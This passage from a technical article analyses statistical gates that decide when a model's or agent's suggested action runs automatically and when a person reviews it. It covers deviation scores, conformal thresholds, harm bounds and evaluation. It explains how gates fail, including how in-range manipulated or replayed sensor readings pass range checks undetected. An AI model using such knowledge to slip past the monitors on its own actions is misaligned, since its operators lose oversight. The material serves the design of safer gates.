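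They also show that the sum is close to the best possible test when more than about √d of the d features shift, and the maximum is close to the best when fewer than about d^(1/4) do. With 10,000 features, these thresholds are about 100 and 10. Between them, both tests miss shifts that a better test would detect.

The same contrast appears in older methods for combining p-values. A feature's p-value is the chance that an ordinary reading would deviate at least as much as the current one. Bonferroni's method blocks if the smallest p-value is below α/d, where α is the false-block rate that the designer will accept. For features with the same distribution, this is a maximum rule. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms:

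F = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_d)

If the features are independent, F follows a chi-square distribution with 2d degrees of freedom for ordinary inputs, a result that *CODiT* (2022) uses to detect unfamiliar time series. Fisher's method behaves like the sum of squares. Donoho and Jin (2004) proved in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* that, with very many features, Fisher's method cannot detect a shift that affects far fewer than √d of them by at most √(2 ln d) each.

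Their alternative, higher criticism, began as a count rule. They retell a story by the statistician John Tukey in which a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the surplus as

HC = √d × (share of p-values at or below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

and treating values of 2 or more as notable. Here α is the cut-off for a single test. The psychologist's result gives −0.43. For the 20-feature count rule, four features beyond 2 standard deviations give 3.3 and three give 2.2. Tukey's cut-off would therefore block at three, and with it about 6% of ordinary inputs.

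Donoho and Jin calculate HC at every α up to a chosen maximum and keep the largest value. In effect, this applies a count rule at every possible limit for "out of range". They proved that, as d grows, this method detects sparse shifts essentially wherever the best possible test could, even when the number of shifted features and the size of the shifts are unknown.

This guarantee is worth little for a gate with 20 sensors. Donoho and Jin's simulation used a million features, of which 1,000 were shifted by about 2, and they warn that detecting shifts near the theoretical limit can require enormous numbers of features. The basic statistic is also erratic, because one tiny p-value can dominate it. A later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014), gives simulated alarm thresholds for 1,000 features at a 1% false-alarm rate: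 10.08 for the basic version and 3.95 for a version that ignores p-values of 1/d or less. Higher criticism makes more sense for a gate that monitors thousands of a neural network's internal values.

Designers of such detectors have already had to choose between sparse and dense methods. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) uses Simes' method because it suits sparse signals. Simes' method sorts the p-values and blocks if the i-th smallest is at most iα/d for any i. With i = 1 this is Bonferroni's condition, so Simes' method blocks everything that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) proposes a test that beat the Fisher, Bonferroni and Simes methods on image data. The test assumes that an unfamiliar image lowers all its familiarity scores by at least a small amount. A broken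 pressure sensor does not produce this kind of dense shift in a known direction. The derivation also treats the scores as independent, which Reehorst and Schniter do not expect to be true in practice.

### The case for counting

The best argument for a count is that it depends very little on the tails of the distribution. Suppose the 20 features follow a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. This distribution resembles the normal near the centre but produces extreme values more often. With the limits unchanged, false blocks rise from 1.2% to 1.5% under the count rule and from 1.0% to 12% under the maximum rule.

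A designer could set the maximum rule's limits from data instead of assuming a normal distribution, but this requires many cases. To keep false blocks at 1% across 20 features, each feature may exceed its limits only about 0.05% of the time. By the 2/(n + 1) formula, even the full training range is too narrow with fewer than about 4,000 training cases. With the waterworks' 1,000 cases, the widest limits the data can justify are the training ranges. The maximum rule then becomes the count rule with k = 0, which blocks 3.9% of ordinary inputs.

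A count also does not depend on units. It stays the same when pressure is converted from bar to pascals or when every flow reading is replaced by its logarithm, although taking logarithms would change the excess, the standardised deviation and the Mahalanobis distance.

A single extreme reading also cannot dominate a count. This seems to be a defect in case A, but whether it is one elsewhere depends on the model. In a linear model or a ReLU network, the output can keep changing as a reading becomes more extreme, so the size of the deviation matters. A decision tree only checks which side of each split a reading falls on. If its highest split on pressure is at 5.5 bar, it gives the same output for 6.1 bar and 500 bar, so a magnitude rule that blocks only the 500 bar reading does so because of a difference that doesn't affect the action. Clipping inputs to their training ranges before the model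 uses them has a similar effect for any model.

One 500 bar reading among the training cases would distort standardised scores as well as training ranges, because it would raise the standard deviation of pressure from about 0.6 bar to about 16 bar. A later fault at 500 bar would still stand out, at more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, but a fault at 30 bar would be only 1.6 standard deviations away. A count rule with quantile limits would flag the pressure in both cases, but it would block the action only if other features were also out of range.

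Finally, an operator can act on a count. A message such as "Three sensors out of range: water temperature and two flow meters, all high" shows where to look, whereas a D² of 80 does not. *mop*, by Cobos, Owens and colleagues, provides this kind of output for ecological models, including the number of variables out of range, their names and whether each is too low or too high. Magnitude scores can also be explained. GRASS's tool identifies the variable whose removal would most reduce the Mahalanobis distance. In case C, though, removing the outflow or the temperature reduces it equally, and the operator needs to know about both.

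### Combined rules

The waterworks could block an action if three or more sensors are out of range or if any sensor has an excess above 0.5. This combined rule blocks cases A and B, each of which gets past one of the simple rules, but it still lets the action run in case C.

If a rule blocks an input whenever either of two separate rules would, its false-block rate is at most the sum of their rates, however the features are correlated. Combining the count and maximum rules from the comparison in this way gives a false-block rate of 2.1%. The combined rule blocks 99% of inputs with one feature shifted by 6 and 91% of those with ten features shifted by 2.

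A designer who wants to keep false blocks at 1% can allow each part of the rule half of that. *Adaptive Test for High Dimensional Quantile Regression* (2025) argues that a test keeps most of its power when its false-alarm rate is halved. This holds in the 20-feature example, where a rule that blocks if the sum of squares exceeds 40.0 or any feature exceeds 3.66 has a false-block rate of at most 1%, and still blocks at least 99% of inputs with a single large shift and 93% of those with ten moderate shifts. For well-behaved data, this rule is a better gate than the count.

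*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) uses a more elaborate rule, the Cauchy combination, which converts the p-values of the sum and the maximum to cot(πp) and averages the results. A small p-value produces a large positive number, so either test can trigger an alarm, but a p-value close to 1 produces a large negative number. If the maximum test gave 0.001 and the sum test 0.999, the two would cancel exactly. Such a pair is unlikely, but a rule that blocks when either test raises an alarm would still block in that case, and it is easier to explain.

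Hospitals have tried combined rules on a large scale. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives each vital sign, such as pulse or breathing rate, 0 to 3 points depending on how abnormal it is, and staff call a doctor when the total reaches 5. Because no sign can add more than 3, the total is a compromise between a count and a sum. Under the recommended protocol, staff also escalate when any single sign scores 3. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores*, calculated that calling a doctor for single scores of 3 would have raised doctors' workload by 40% and the number of adverse outcomes detected from 2.99 to 3.08 a day. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* found a similar trade-off on a 24-bed ward for older patients. Over ten days, the extra trigger would detect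 about one more true event and raise about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false.

The evidence is mixed. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system*, a study of 1,586 emergency patients, found that a rule based on single vital signs was more strongly associated with death than any cut-off on the total score, although every rule predicted death poorly. These scores measure distance from good health, not from a model's training data, so studies of them are evidence only about the form of the rule.

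The number of extra actions the second trigger blocks depends mostly on where its limit is set. Many ward patients have one vital sign that scores 3, so a limit at that score would block actions often. With normally distributed data and 1,000 training cases, an excess of 0.5 lies more than 6 standard deviations from the mean, which an ordinary reading almost never reaches. At the waterworks, the extra blocks would come almost entirely from faulty sensors, most of which need attention anyway.

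### Wrong inputs that stay in range

Every gate based on ranges passes a false reading that stays within them. If the pressure sensor sticks at 4 bar while the true pressure falls to 1.5, the excess and the count are both 0, and the model suggests an action based on the wrong pressure. Someone who manipulates the readings can exploit this by keeping each one between its training minimum and maximum.

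Scores that use joint structure make this harder. A stuck sensor will eventually disagree with its neighbours, and an attacker has to change several readings consistently. But an attacker who can replace all 20 readings could replay a complete training case from an ordinary day. Its distance to the nearest training case is exactly 0, so a gate that checks only the current input can't tell it from a real ordinary day. Such a gate also can't detect that the plant has changed, for example after a stronger pump is installed, if accurate readings still resemble the training cases but the action that used to suit them is now wrong.

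## Choosing the threshold: costs, guarantees and their assumptions

Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, sets a threshold by comparing the expected cost of acting with the cost of asking. Let p be the probability that a suggested action is wrong, H the harm if it is, and C the cost of a review. The action should run automatically only if

p × H < C

If a wrong pump setting costs 100 and a review costs 2, an action should run without review only if its probability of error, p, is below 2%. At a 1% chance of error, the expected cost of running the action is 1, so it should run. At 5%, the expected cost is 5, so a review is cheaper.

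*Act or Escalate?* (2026), on when language models should hand a decision to a person, compares the same two costs but states the threshold as the model's confidence that it is right. Here, the model would need to be at least 98% confident to act without review. The paper also considers models whose confidence is systematically biased. A model that overstates its chance of being right by 3 percentage points will run some actions that have only a 95% chance of being right, accepting an expected harm of 5 to avoid a review that costs 2.

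*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the loss that remains after review to the comparison, since reviewers also make mistakes. If the waterworks' operators still choose a harmful setting in 1% of reviews, the expected loss per review rises from 2 to 2 + 1 = 3, and the limit on p rises to 3%. The paper also caps the share of cases that reviewers can handle. Under the paper's rules, a system does not qualify for autonomous processing if no threshold satisfies every limit, and the threshold may not be loosened after the test errors are seen.

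The harm also differs between actions. If a wrong 1% pump adjustment costs 1, a review costing 2 is never worthwhile, even when the adjustment is certain to be wrong. If wrongly cutting off a district costs 10,000, the same review is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.02%. A single deviation threshold for both actions will therefore cause too many reviews of adjustments, too few of cut-offs, or both.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, simulated software agents whose actions ranged from harmless look-ups to irreversible changes. When a gate gave the most scrutiny to the actions most likely to fail, 14.75% of tasks included at least one seriously harmful failure. Ranking actions by probability times harm reduced this to 5.82% with the same amount of computing. Under the CASEL method, which chooses the least demanding adequate check for each action, 7.02% of tasks had such a failure and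 8.7% of actions went to a person, compared with 12.6% for the ranking. Setting a fixed risk budget for each task raised CASEL's share of tasks with such failures to 11.82%, because once the budget ran out the gate used its checks on low-risk actions. The researchers assumed how well each kind of check works, so their simulation compares ways of allocating checks and does not predict results in practice.

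### From deviation to probability of error

Chow's rule needs the probability p that a suggestion is wrong, which a deviation score doesn't provide. A Mahalanobis D² of 50 means an input is unusual, but the model might be wrong on such inputs 1% of the time or 60% of the time. To find out, the waterworks needs past suggestions with known outcomes. It can group them by score and calculate the share of wrong suggestions in each group. Suppose 0.5% were wrong when D² was below 20, 1.5% between 20 and 35, and 6% above 35. A 2% limit on p then puts the threshold at 35. Isotonic regression does the same without fixed groups, by fitting an error rate that never falls as the score rises. Zhang and colleagues used it to turn a raw failure score into a probability. When they left it out, the share of tasks with a seriously harmful failure rose by 1.2 percentage points.

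Data are scarcest for inputs that score near the threshold, which matter most for setting it. To be 95% confident that the error rate on such inputs is below 2%, the waterworks needs 149 of them without a single error. If only 1% of ordinary inputs score that high, it would have to collect about 14,900 inputs to get 149. It has 1,000, which would supply about ten.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) bounds the extra cost of deciding with an estimated probability instead of the true one. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled observations of the rarer outcome. At a waterworks where errors are rare, halving it would take four times as many observed errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a gating rule needs a calibrated confidence estimate, which is also hard to obtain for agents that use software tools.

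An estimated link between score and error also averages over the kinds of deviation in the past data. If most high scores came from heatwaves, and the model's errors were small during them, a burst main with a D² of 80 will get a low error estimate even if the model predicts badly during bursts.

Engineers can also skip the deviation score and learn directly where people do better than the model. In *Regression Under Human Assistance*, De, Okati and colleagues (2019) fitted a regression model while choosing which training cases, up to a fixed number, to leave to people. In experiments on medical diagnosis and content moderation, the method left people the cases on which the model would have made its largest errors. The method requires an estimate of the human error on every training case. The learned rule for dividing cases between people and the model is itself a model, and it is not especially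 reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

### A threshold from familiar cases alone

Without any record of outcomes, the waterworks can still control how often it blocks ordinary inputs. A conformal method ranks each new case among held-out cases, which played no part in fitting the model or the deviation score. With 199 held-out familiar cases and a false-block target of 5%, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the deviation score of each held-out case.
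2. Sort the 199 scores and take the 190th smallest as the threshold.
3. Block a new input if its score is above the threshold.

If the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in places 191 to 200, so the gate blocks it with probability 10/200, or 5%. With n held-out cases and a target block rate of α, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Tied scores can only lower the block rate.

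An equivalent version uses a conformal p-value, a device that Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, build on for a related purpose. For a gate, it is

p-value = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

and the gate blocks when this is 5% or less. The 1 in the numerator stands for the new case itself.

The method works for counts as well as distances. About 191 of the 199 held-out cases should have no sensor out of range, so the 190th smallest count will usually be 0. The rule then becomes k = 0, which stays within the 5% target.

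Using the training cases instead would set the threshold on the largest excess to 0 whatever the target, because every training case has an excess of 0 by construction. If data are too scarce to set any aside, cross-validation can help. *LEASH* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, splits its reference tasks into ten parts and scores each part with an estimator fitted on the other nine. It keeps all steps of a task in the same part because they resemble each other. It then fits a final estimator on all the tasks, so the ranking argument above no longer holds exactly.

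A small held-out set limits how low the target false-block rate can be. With 199 cases, the lowest possible rate above zero is 1 in 200. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 cases. With fewer, the formula gives an infinite threshold, so the gate never blocks. Like the block rates for training ranges, the 5% is an average. The true rate varies from one held-out set to another, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for 199 cases and about 0.5 for 1,999.

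The guarantee does not ensure that the gate will catch unfamiliar inputs, because the calculation used none. It holds even if the score is a random number, in which case the gate would block 5% of ordinary inputs and only 5% of unfamiliar ones. Case C, the burst main, still passes at every conformal threshold if the score is the largest excess.

To control missed cases in the same way, the waterworks would need held-out examples of harmful actions. With 199 examples, it could block every input that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest score among them, and catch at least 95% of further harmful actions on average. This guarantee would cover only the kinds of harm already in the collection, and the threshold might be so low that hardly any actions run.

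### Bounding harm among executed actions

Several papers from 2026 propose methods for limiting the harm from actions that run automatically. These methods need past suggestions labelled harmful or harmless, and they differ in what they divide the harm by. Bai and Jin distinguish expected harm per suggestion from expected harm per executed action. If a gate runs 100 of 1,000 suggestions and 10 of those 100 do damage, the harm rate is 1% of all suggestions but 10% of executed actions.

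Harm per suggestion is easier to bound. For harm that either occurs or doesn't, Bai and Jin's rule runs a new action if

(1 + number of harmful past cases that score no higher than the new one) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 labelled cases and a 2% limit, an action may run automatically only if at most three harmful cases have deviation scores as low as the new input's or lower. The waterworks therefore ranks the harmful cases from least to most deviant and blocks any input that deviates at least as much as the fourth. The bound holds for any score, provided the cases are exchangeable. If only three of the 199 past suggestions did harm, the average harm is already low enough that the rule blocks nothing, not even an action based on a 500 bar reading.

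*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to agents that operate a phone. A separate model estimates the risk of each proposed tap or text entry, and calibration on held-out cases determines how much risk the gate accepts. The paper describes a 1% setting as keeping harmful actions to at most 1% of autonomous actions on average, but its formula divides the number of harmful executed actions by the number of all proposed actions. If the gate executes half of the proposals, up to 2% of executed actions could be harmful within the same bound.

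The harm per executed action is harder to control because it can rise when the threshold gets stricter. For example, a strict threshold might run 50 actions with 2 wrong (4%), while a looser one runs 150 with 3 wrong (2%). *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) takes this into account and looks for the setting that automates the most while keeping the error among released answers below a tolerance. Bai and Jin also bound this quantity, but for a batch of new cases. With one case at a time, their two measures are the same, so a gate that must decide on each pump setting immediately gets only the bound per suggestion.

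Zhang and colleagues offer a bound that suits immediate decisions. They list K candidate thresholds in advance and accept one only if

average harm observed + √(ln(K/δ) / 2m) ≤ ε

Here m is the number of labelled cases that would have run at that threshold, ε is the limit on average harm, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The square root is a safety margin for the limited sample size. With 20 thresholds, δ = 10% and 1,000 cases, it is 0.051, so the waterworks could not certify average harm below 5.1% of the maximum even if it had observed no harm. Certifying 2% would take about 6,600 harmless cases with this formula, but only 263 with an exact binomial calculation, which applies when harm is a yes or no outcome.

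The margin also mattered in their simulation, where it was about 0.010 with 40,000 records. At limits of 0.015 and above, the rule accepted the policy unchanged, with 69.1% of actions running directly and a true average harm of 0.0048. At 0.014 it cut coverage to 62.3%, and at lower limits it could certify nothing. The gate therefore allowed partial automation only in a narrow range of limits just below 0.015.

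The guarantee also assumes that the records are independent and come from the same distribution as the actions in operation. Since actions within a task affect each other, only one record per task may count. The score and the candidate thresholds must be fixed before sampling begins. The bound applies to the average over all actions the gate runs, so harm on heatwave days could be far above the limit while the yearly average stays below it.

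If conditions change in a known way, reweighting the calibration data can help. Feng and colleagues propose counting calibration cases from an app twice if the app is twice as common in use as in the calibration data. Bai and Jin prove that their bounds still hold exactly after such reweighting if the weights are known, and approximately in large samples if the weights are estimated well. But no weight can represent an app that never occurs in the calibration data, which is a serious gap for an OOD gate because its purpose is to handle such inputs.

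A gate that sends only suspicious actions to review also produces no expert labels for the actions it passes. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), on labelling cell types in a stream of biological data, has experts check a random selection of cases. Since every case has some chance of selection, the checked cases can represent the rest, and the long-run error rate approaches its target. The waterworks could likewise have an operator check a random 2% of the actions that pass the gate. However, a long-run average is better suited to cell labelling, where a brief rise in errors matters little if the overall rate is low, than to the waterworks, where a single wrong action could drain a reservoir.

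### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar states

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study agents that can make irreversible mistakes. The agent starts with no knowledge and acts for T steps. At each step it can ask a mentor, who shows it the action they would take, and it receives no other feedback. The aim is to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

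The algorithm is a magnitude rule with an unusual distance, combined with an ordinary learning method that produces the suggested actions. At each step:

1. The agent observes the current state, and the learning method suggests an action.
2. The agent searches its memory for states in which the mentor chose that same action, and finds the distance to the nearest one.
3. If the distance is greater than ε, or there is no such state, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state with the answer.
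4. If the distance is ε or less, the agent takes the suggested action.

The agent also asks the mentor at random moments so that the learning method can improve. In a familiar state, it uses the answer only for learning. It still takes its own suggested action, even if the mentor's answer differs, and does not add the answer to the memory used in step 2.

Because the action must also match, this is stricter than a plain nearest-neighbour check. An input may lie close to hundreds of stored states and still trigger a question if the mentor did something else in all of them. In case C, the model suggests more pumping. If the mentor has only pumped that much on hot days with high outflow, the nearest matching state is far from a January night, so the agent asks.

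The safety proof rests on an assumption called local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Using the mentor's answer from a nearby state changes the chance of catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the states. If L is 0.1 and the states are 0.05 apart, the difference is at most half a percentage point. In the paper's example, a spot that measures 3.1 mm on an X-ray instead of 3 mm should hardly change the risk of cancer.

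The agent adds no risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor when it asks the mentor or when the suggested action matches the mentor's. When a wrong suggestion passes the gate, the mentor has already chosen the same action in a state at most ε away, so the added risk is at most Lε. If the learning method makes R wrong suggestions on average, the total added risk is at most LεR.

A smaller ε makes each mistake less dangerous but leads to more questions. Excluding states stored after wrong suggestions, any two stored states with the same action are more than ε apart, so only a limited number fit in a bounded space. This limit grows like 1/ε^n, where n is the number of features. Halving ε multiplies it by 4 with two features, by about 1,000 with ten, and by about a million with 20.

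Plaut and colleagues balance the two by setting

ε = T^(−1/(n+1))

and asking at random about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times in total. Ignoring other factors, the learning method then makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong suggestions. Multiplying by ε gives a total added risk of T^(−1/(2n+2)), which goes to 0 as T grows. The number of questions grows more slowly than T, so the share of steps with a question also goes to 0. They prove further that the total reward the agent loses compared with the mentor, known as regret, grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithmic and constant factors. The average loss per step therefore vanishes, even though the mentor and the agent may end up in quite different states.

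### The price of dimension

The guarantee becomes weak as the number of features grows. The table gives the main terms, ignoring constants and logarithms, for T = 1,000,000, which is just under two years at one decision a minute.

| Features (n) | Distance limit ε | Questions about unfamiliar states | Random questions | Added risk over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
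| 10 | 0.28 | 285,000 | 530,000 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 518,000 | 720,000 | 0.72 |

The random questions are the largest part of the query bound. The agent asks at about one step in ten with two features, more than half with ten, and nearly three quarters with the waterworks' 20 sensors. T would have to be 10^42 to bring the last column down to 0.10 with 20 features. The omitted factors weaken the bounds further. One is the natural logarithm of T, about 14 here, so even the 0.10 for two features guarantees little unless L is small.

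These are worst-case bounds, and the agent may need fewer questions on real data. If the sensors mostly move together, for example, the states fill only a small part of the 20-dimensional space, so there is less to cover. The waterworks also has 1,000 past cases with an operator's choice in each. Plaut and colleagues suggest that such an initial dataset could improve the bounds considerably, but their theorem does not include one.

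The theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known and not too complex class. The agent must observe the full state and measure distances perfectly, which the paper compares to having a perfect OOD detector. The paper also states that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The theorem is useful for gate design because it proves that a distance check can, in principle, prevent irreversible mistakes without the agent asking the mentor for help forever, and it identifies the conditions this depends on.

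### When similar states need different actions

Local generalization fails when a small change in the readings requires a different action. Suppose a safety valve at the waterworks closes at 6 bar. At 5.9 bar the mentor increases pumping, but at 6.1 bar the same action bursts a pipe. If the agent has stored the state at 5.9 bar and the learning method suggests more pumping at 6.1 bar, the gate finds a close match and lets the action run.

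The bound then loses its factor of Lε. A wrong suggestion near the valve's limit can cause the full harm instead of a small fraction of it, and the only protection left is that the learning method eventually stops making such suggestions. Random questions help it do so, but when harm can't be undone, one error may be catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues cite their earlier proof that, without local generalization, no algorithm can guarantee avoiding catastrophe, even if the mentor follows a fairly simple rule.

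They reply that a good description of the state would not place such cases close together. If cancer risk jumped at 3 mm, spots of 3 and 3.1 mm would not be similar, and the distance should reflect that. This is easy when the limit is known. The waterworks can add a feature for whether the pressure is above 6 bar and never match states on opposite sides. The same method works for the aldehydes whose mechanism of toxicity changes above 10 carbon atoms, but only because chemists have discovered where the change occurs. A designer who does not know about a boundary cannot build it into the distance, and a smaller ε only narrows the band in which the gate fails.

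Missing information is a worse problem. If a repair crew is working inside a main and no sensor records it, the readings may be identical to those from an ordinary day when the mentor opened the valve, and the action then passes as a repeat of that training case would. The waterworks would have to add the crew's location to the inputs or require approval for every opening of that valve.

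## How gates are tested and scored

A test can measure whether a gate flags unfamiliar inputs or whether it stops harmful actions, and a gate can do well on one and badly on the other. If a sensor breaks but the model doesn't use its readings, the suggested action may still be safe. Blocking that action counts as a success if the test scores unfamiliarity, and as a false block if it scores harm. If the model suggests a damaging setting in response to a familiar input, a gate that lets it run has classified the input correctly but failed to stop a harmful action.

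*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treated detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as related problems. Most research on OOD detection has since focused on images of objects outside the model's classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) calls detecting such images the classical approach and failure detection the modern one.

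### A perfect detector that misses errors

Most papers on OOD detection say their purpose is to catch a classifier's failures, but they test whether a method can tell one set of images from another, as Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) adds that such tests penalize a detector for flagging a familiar image that the model gets wrong, even though a safety gate should block it.

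Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should test gates on the model's errors instead, for two reasons. First, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is unclear. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, but no step was obviously the one that made the photographs out-of-distribution. Errors, by contrast, are easy to identify if the test images have labels. Second, models get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong, so even an agreed boundary would not separate good predictions from bad.

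One study paired each of three standard image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar image. Three kinds showed objects from unknown classes, three were altered by brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and three contained small changes designed to fool the model. Testing each pairing with two network designs gave 54 combinations.

They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by blocking exactly the images they knew were unfamiliar, and counted how many of the model's errors this caught. With objects from unknown classes, where every prediction is wrong by definition, the median share of errors caught was still below 93%. The missed errors were on ordinary images, which a perfect OOD detector lets through. With altered images, the detector caught a smaller share of errors and also blocked many correct predictions.

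Even the 93% figure is inflated by the share of unfamiliar images in the test. If half the images are unfamiliar, and the model errs on all of those and on 7% of the familiar ones, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 100 of every 107 errors. In a working system, only 1% of inputs might be unfamiliar. The model would then make 100 errors on unfamiliar inputs and 693 on familiar ones in every 10,000 inputs, and the same detector would catch 13% of the errors.

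Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the rankings depended on whether the detectors were scored on catching errors or unfamiliar images. A method called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. It blocks an image if the network's internal values fall outside the ranges found in training, so it is essentially a count rule with k = 0. Guérin and colleagues improved it by computing the ranges without the training images that the model had misclassified. The average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of blocks that were justified stayed at about 68%. The waterworks could do the same by dropping past cases that its model fits badly.

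In *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) set a limit on model uncertainty. The limit blocked 10% of slides from their own centre and about 50% of slides from other centres, but accuracy on the outside slides that passed was no better than on all the test slides.

### The case for flagging unfamiliar inputs

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, defends OOD detection as a goal by arguing that a model should not make predictions about inputs of a new kind at all. This is hard to dispute for a classifier. A model that knows only cats and dogs cannot label an aeroplane correctly, so flagging the aeroplane as unfamiliar also prevents an error. The argument is weaker for a pump setting, because some setting is right even in a heatwave, and the model may find it. *Uncertainty in Machine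 Learning* (2026), a tutorial, goes further and states that a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set. That claim is too strong, since the model still classified 80% of the brightened photographs correctly after the first step.

A better defence is that some unfamiliar inputs make both the model's predictions and its own confidence signals unreliable. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that accuracy on EEG recordings fell almost to chance on unfamiliar data, while the model's confidence barely separated familiar recordings from unfamiliar ones. The paper calls OOD detection a "safety net" for such cases.

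*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a model that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Three of the Guérin paper's four authors also worked on it. Its OOD gate computes four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and blocks if any leaves its usual range. This is a count rule with quantile limits and k = 0. The paper compared this gate with one that checks the model's internal values, and scored both on the model's errors. The percentages below follow from its results.

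| Images | Model wrong | Range check: images blocked | Range check: errors caught | Internal check: images blocked | Internal check: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 19% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| Light noise | 32% | 99.8% | 100% | 15% | 12% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 13% | 6% |

On ordinary images the range check was almost useless, since a gate that blocks 19% of images at random catches about 19% of the errors. The internal check caught as many errors while blocking far fewer images. Under heavy noise, the model was wrong on four images in five. The internal check did worse than chance there, and the range check blocked every image. Under light noise, the model was still right on two images in three, but the range check blocked nearly all images. Frosted blur nearly doubled the errors without changing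 how often the range check blocked, presumably because the blur hardly affects the four properties.

This is a good reason to keep a separate check on the input, but not to score that check on unfamiliarity alone. Dario and colleagues recommend running it before the internal check, but concede that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use. With a third check, on the aircraft's position and attitude, the combined system caught about half the errors on ordinary images but needlessly blocked 31% of all images.

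Unlike Guérin, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) accept the detection of unfamiliar inputs as a goal, but they argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common methods do not measure unfamiliarity. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks need not learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they showed such a network dogs, the Mahalanobis distance on its internal values separated them from the familiar images hardly better than chance. A gate on raw sensor readings avoids this problem, though Li and colleagues found that models of the images themselves can also fail badly.

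In practice, evaluations should report both results. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a skin-lesion model and finds weaknesses in both on outside data. If only one figure decides whether actions run automatically, it should be the one about harm.

### Scores that cover every threshold

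The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs blocked against the share of familiar inputs blocked at each threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If three unfamiliar inputs have a D² of 30, 45 and 80, and two familiar ones have 10 and 35, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

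The same calculation can compare wrong and right predictions instead of unfamiliar and familiar inputs. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used it this way on ordinary photographs and obtained 0.92 for the classifier's confidence but 0.82 for distance from the predicted class in the training data. Adding distance to two confidence signals made the result worse. The experiment used one network, one dataset and no unfamiliar images, so it shows only that distance was the poorer guide to errors on familiar inputs. Simple confidence was also the best method overall in the broader comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, which included many kinds of shift.

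AUROC does not measure how well a gate performs at the threshold it actually uses. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) describes a detector trained on everyday objects that had an AUROC of 0.90 against photographs of house numbers. At the threshold that blocked 5% of familiar images, it let through 51% of the house numbers but only 4% of the images from another collection.

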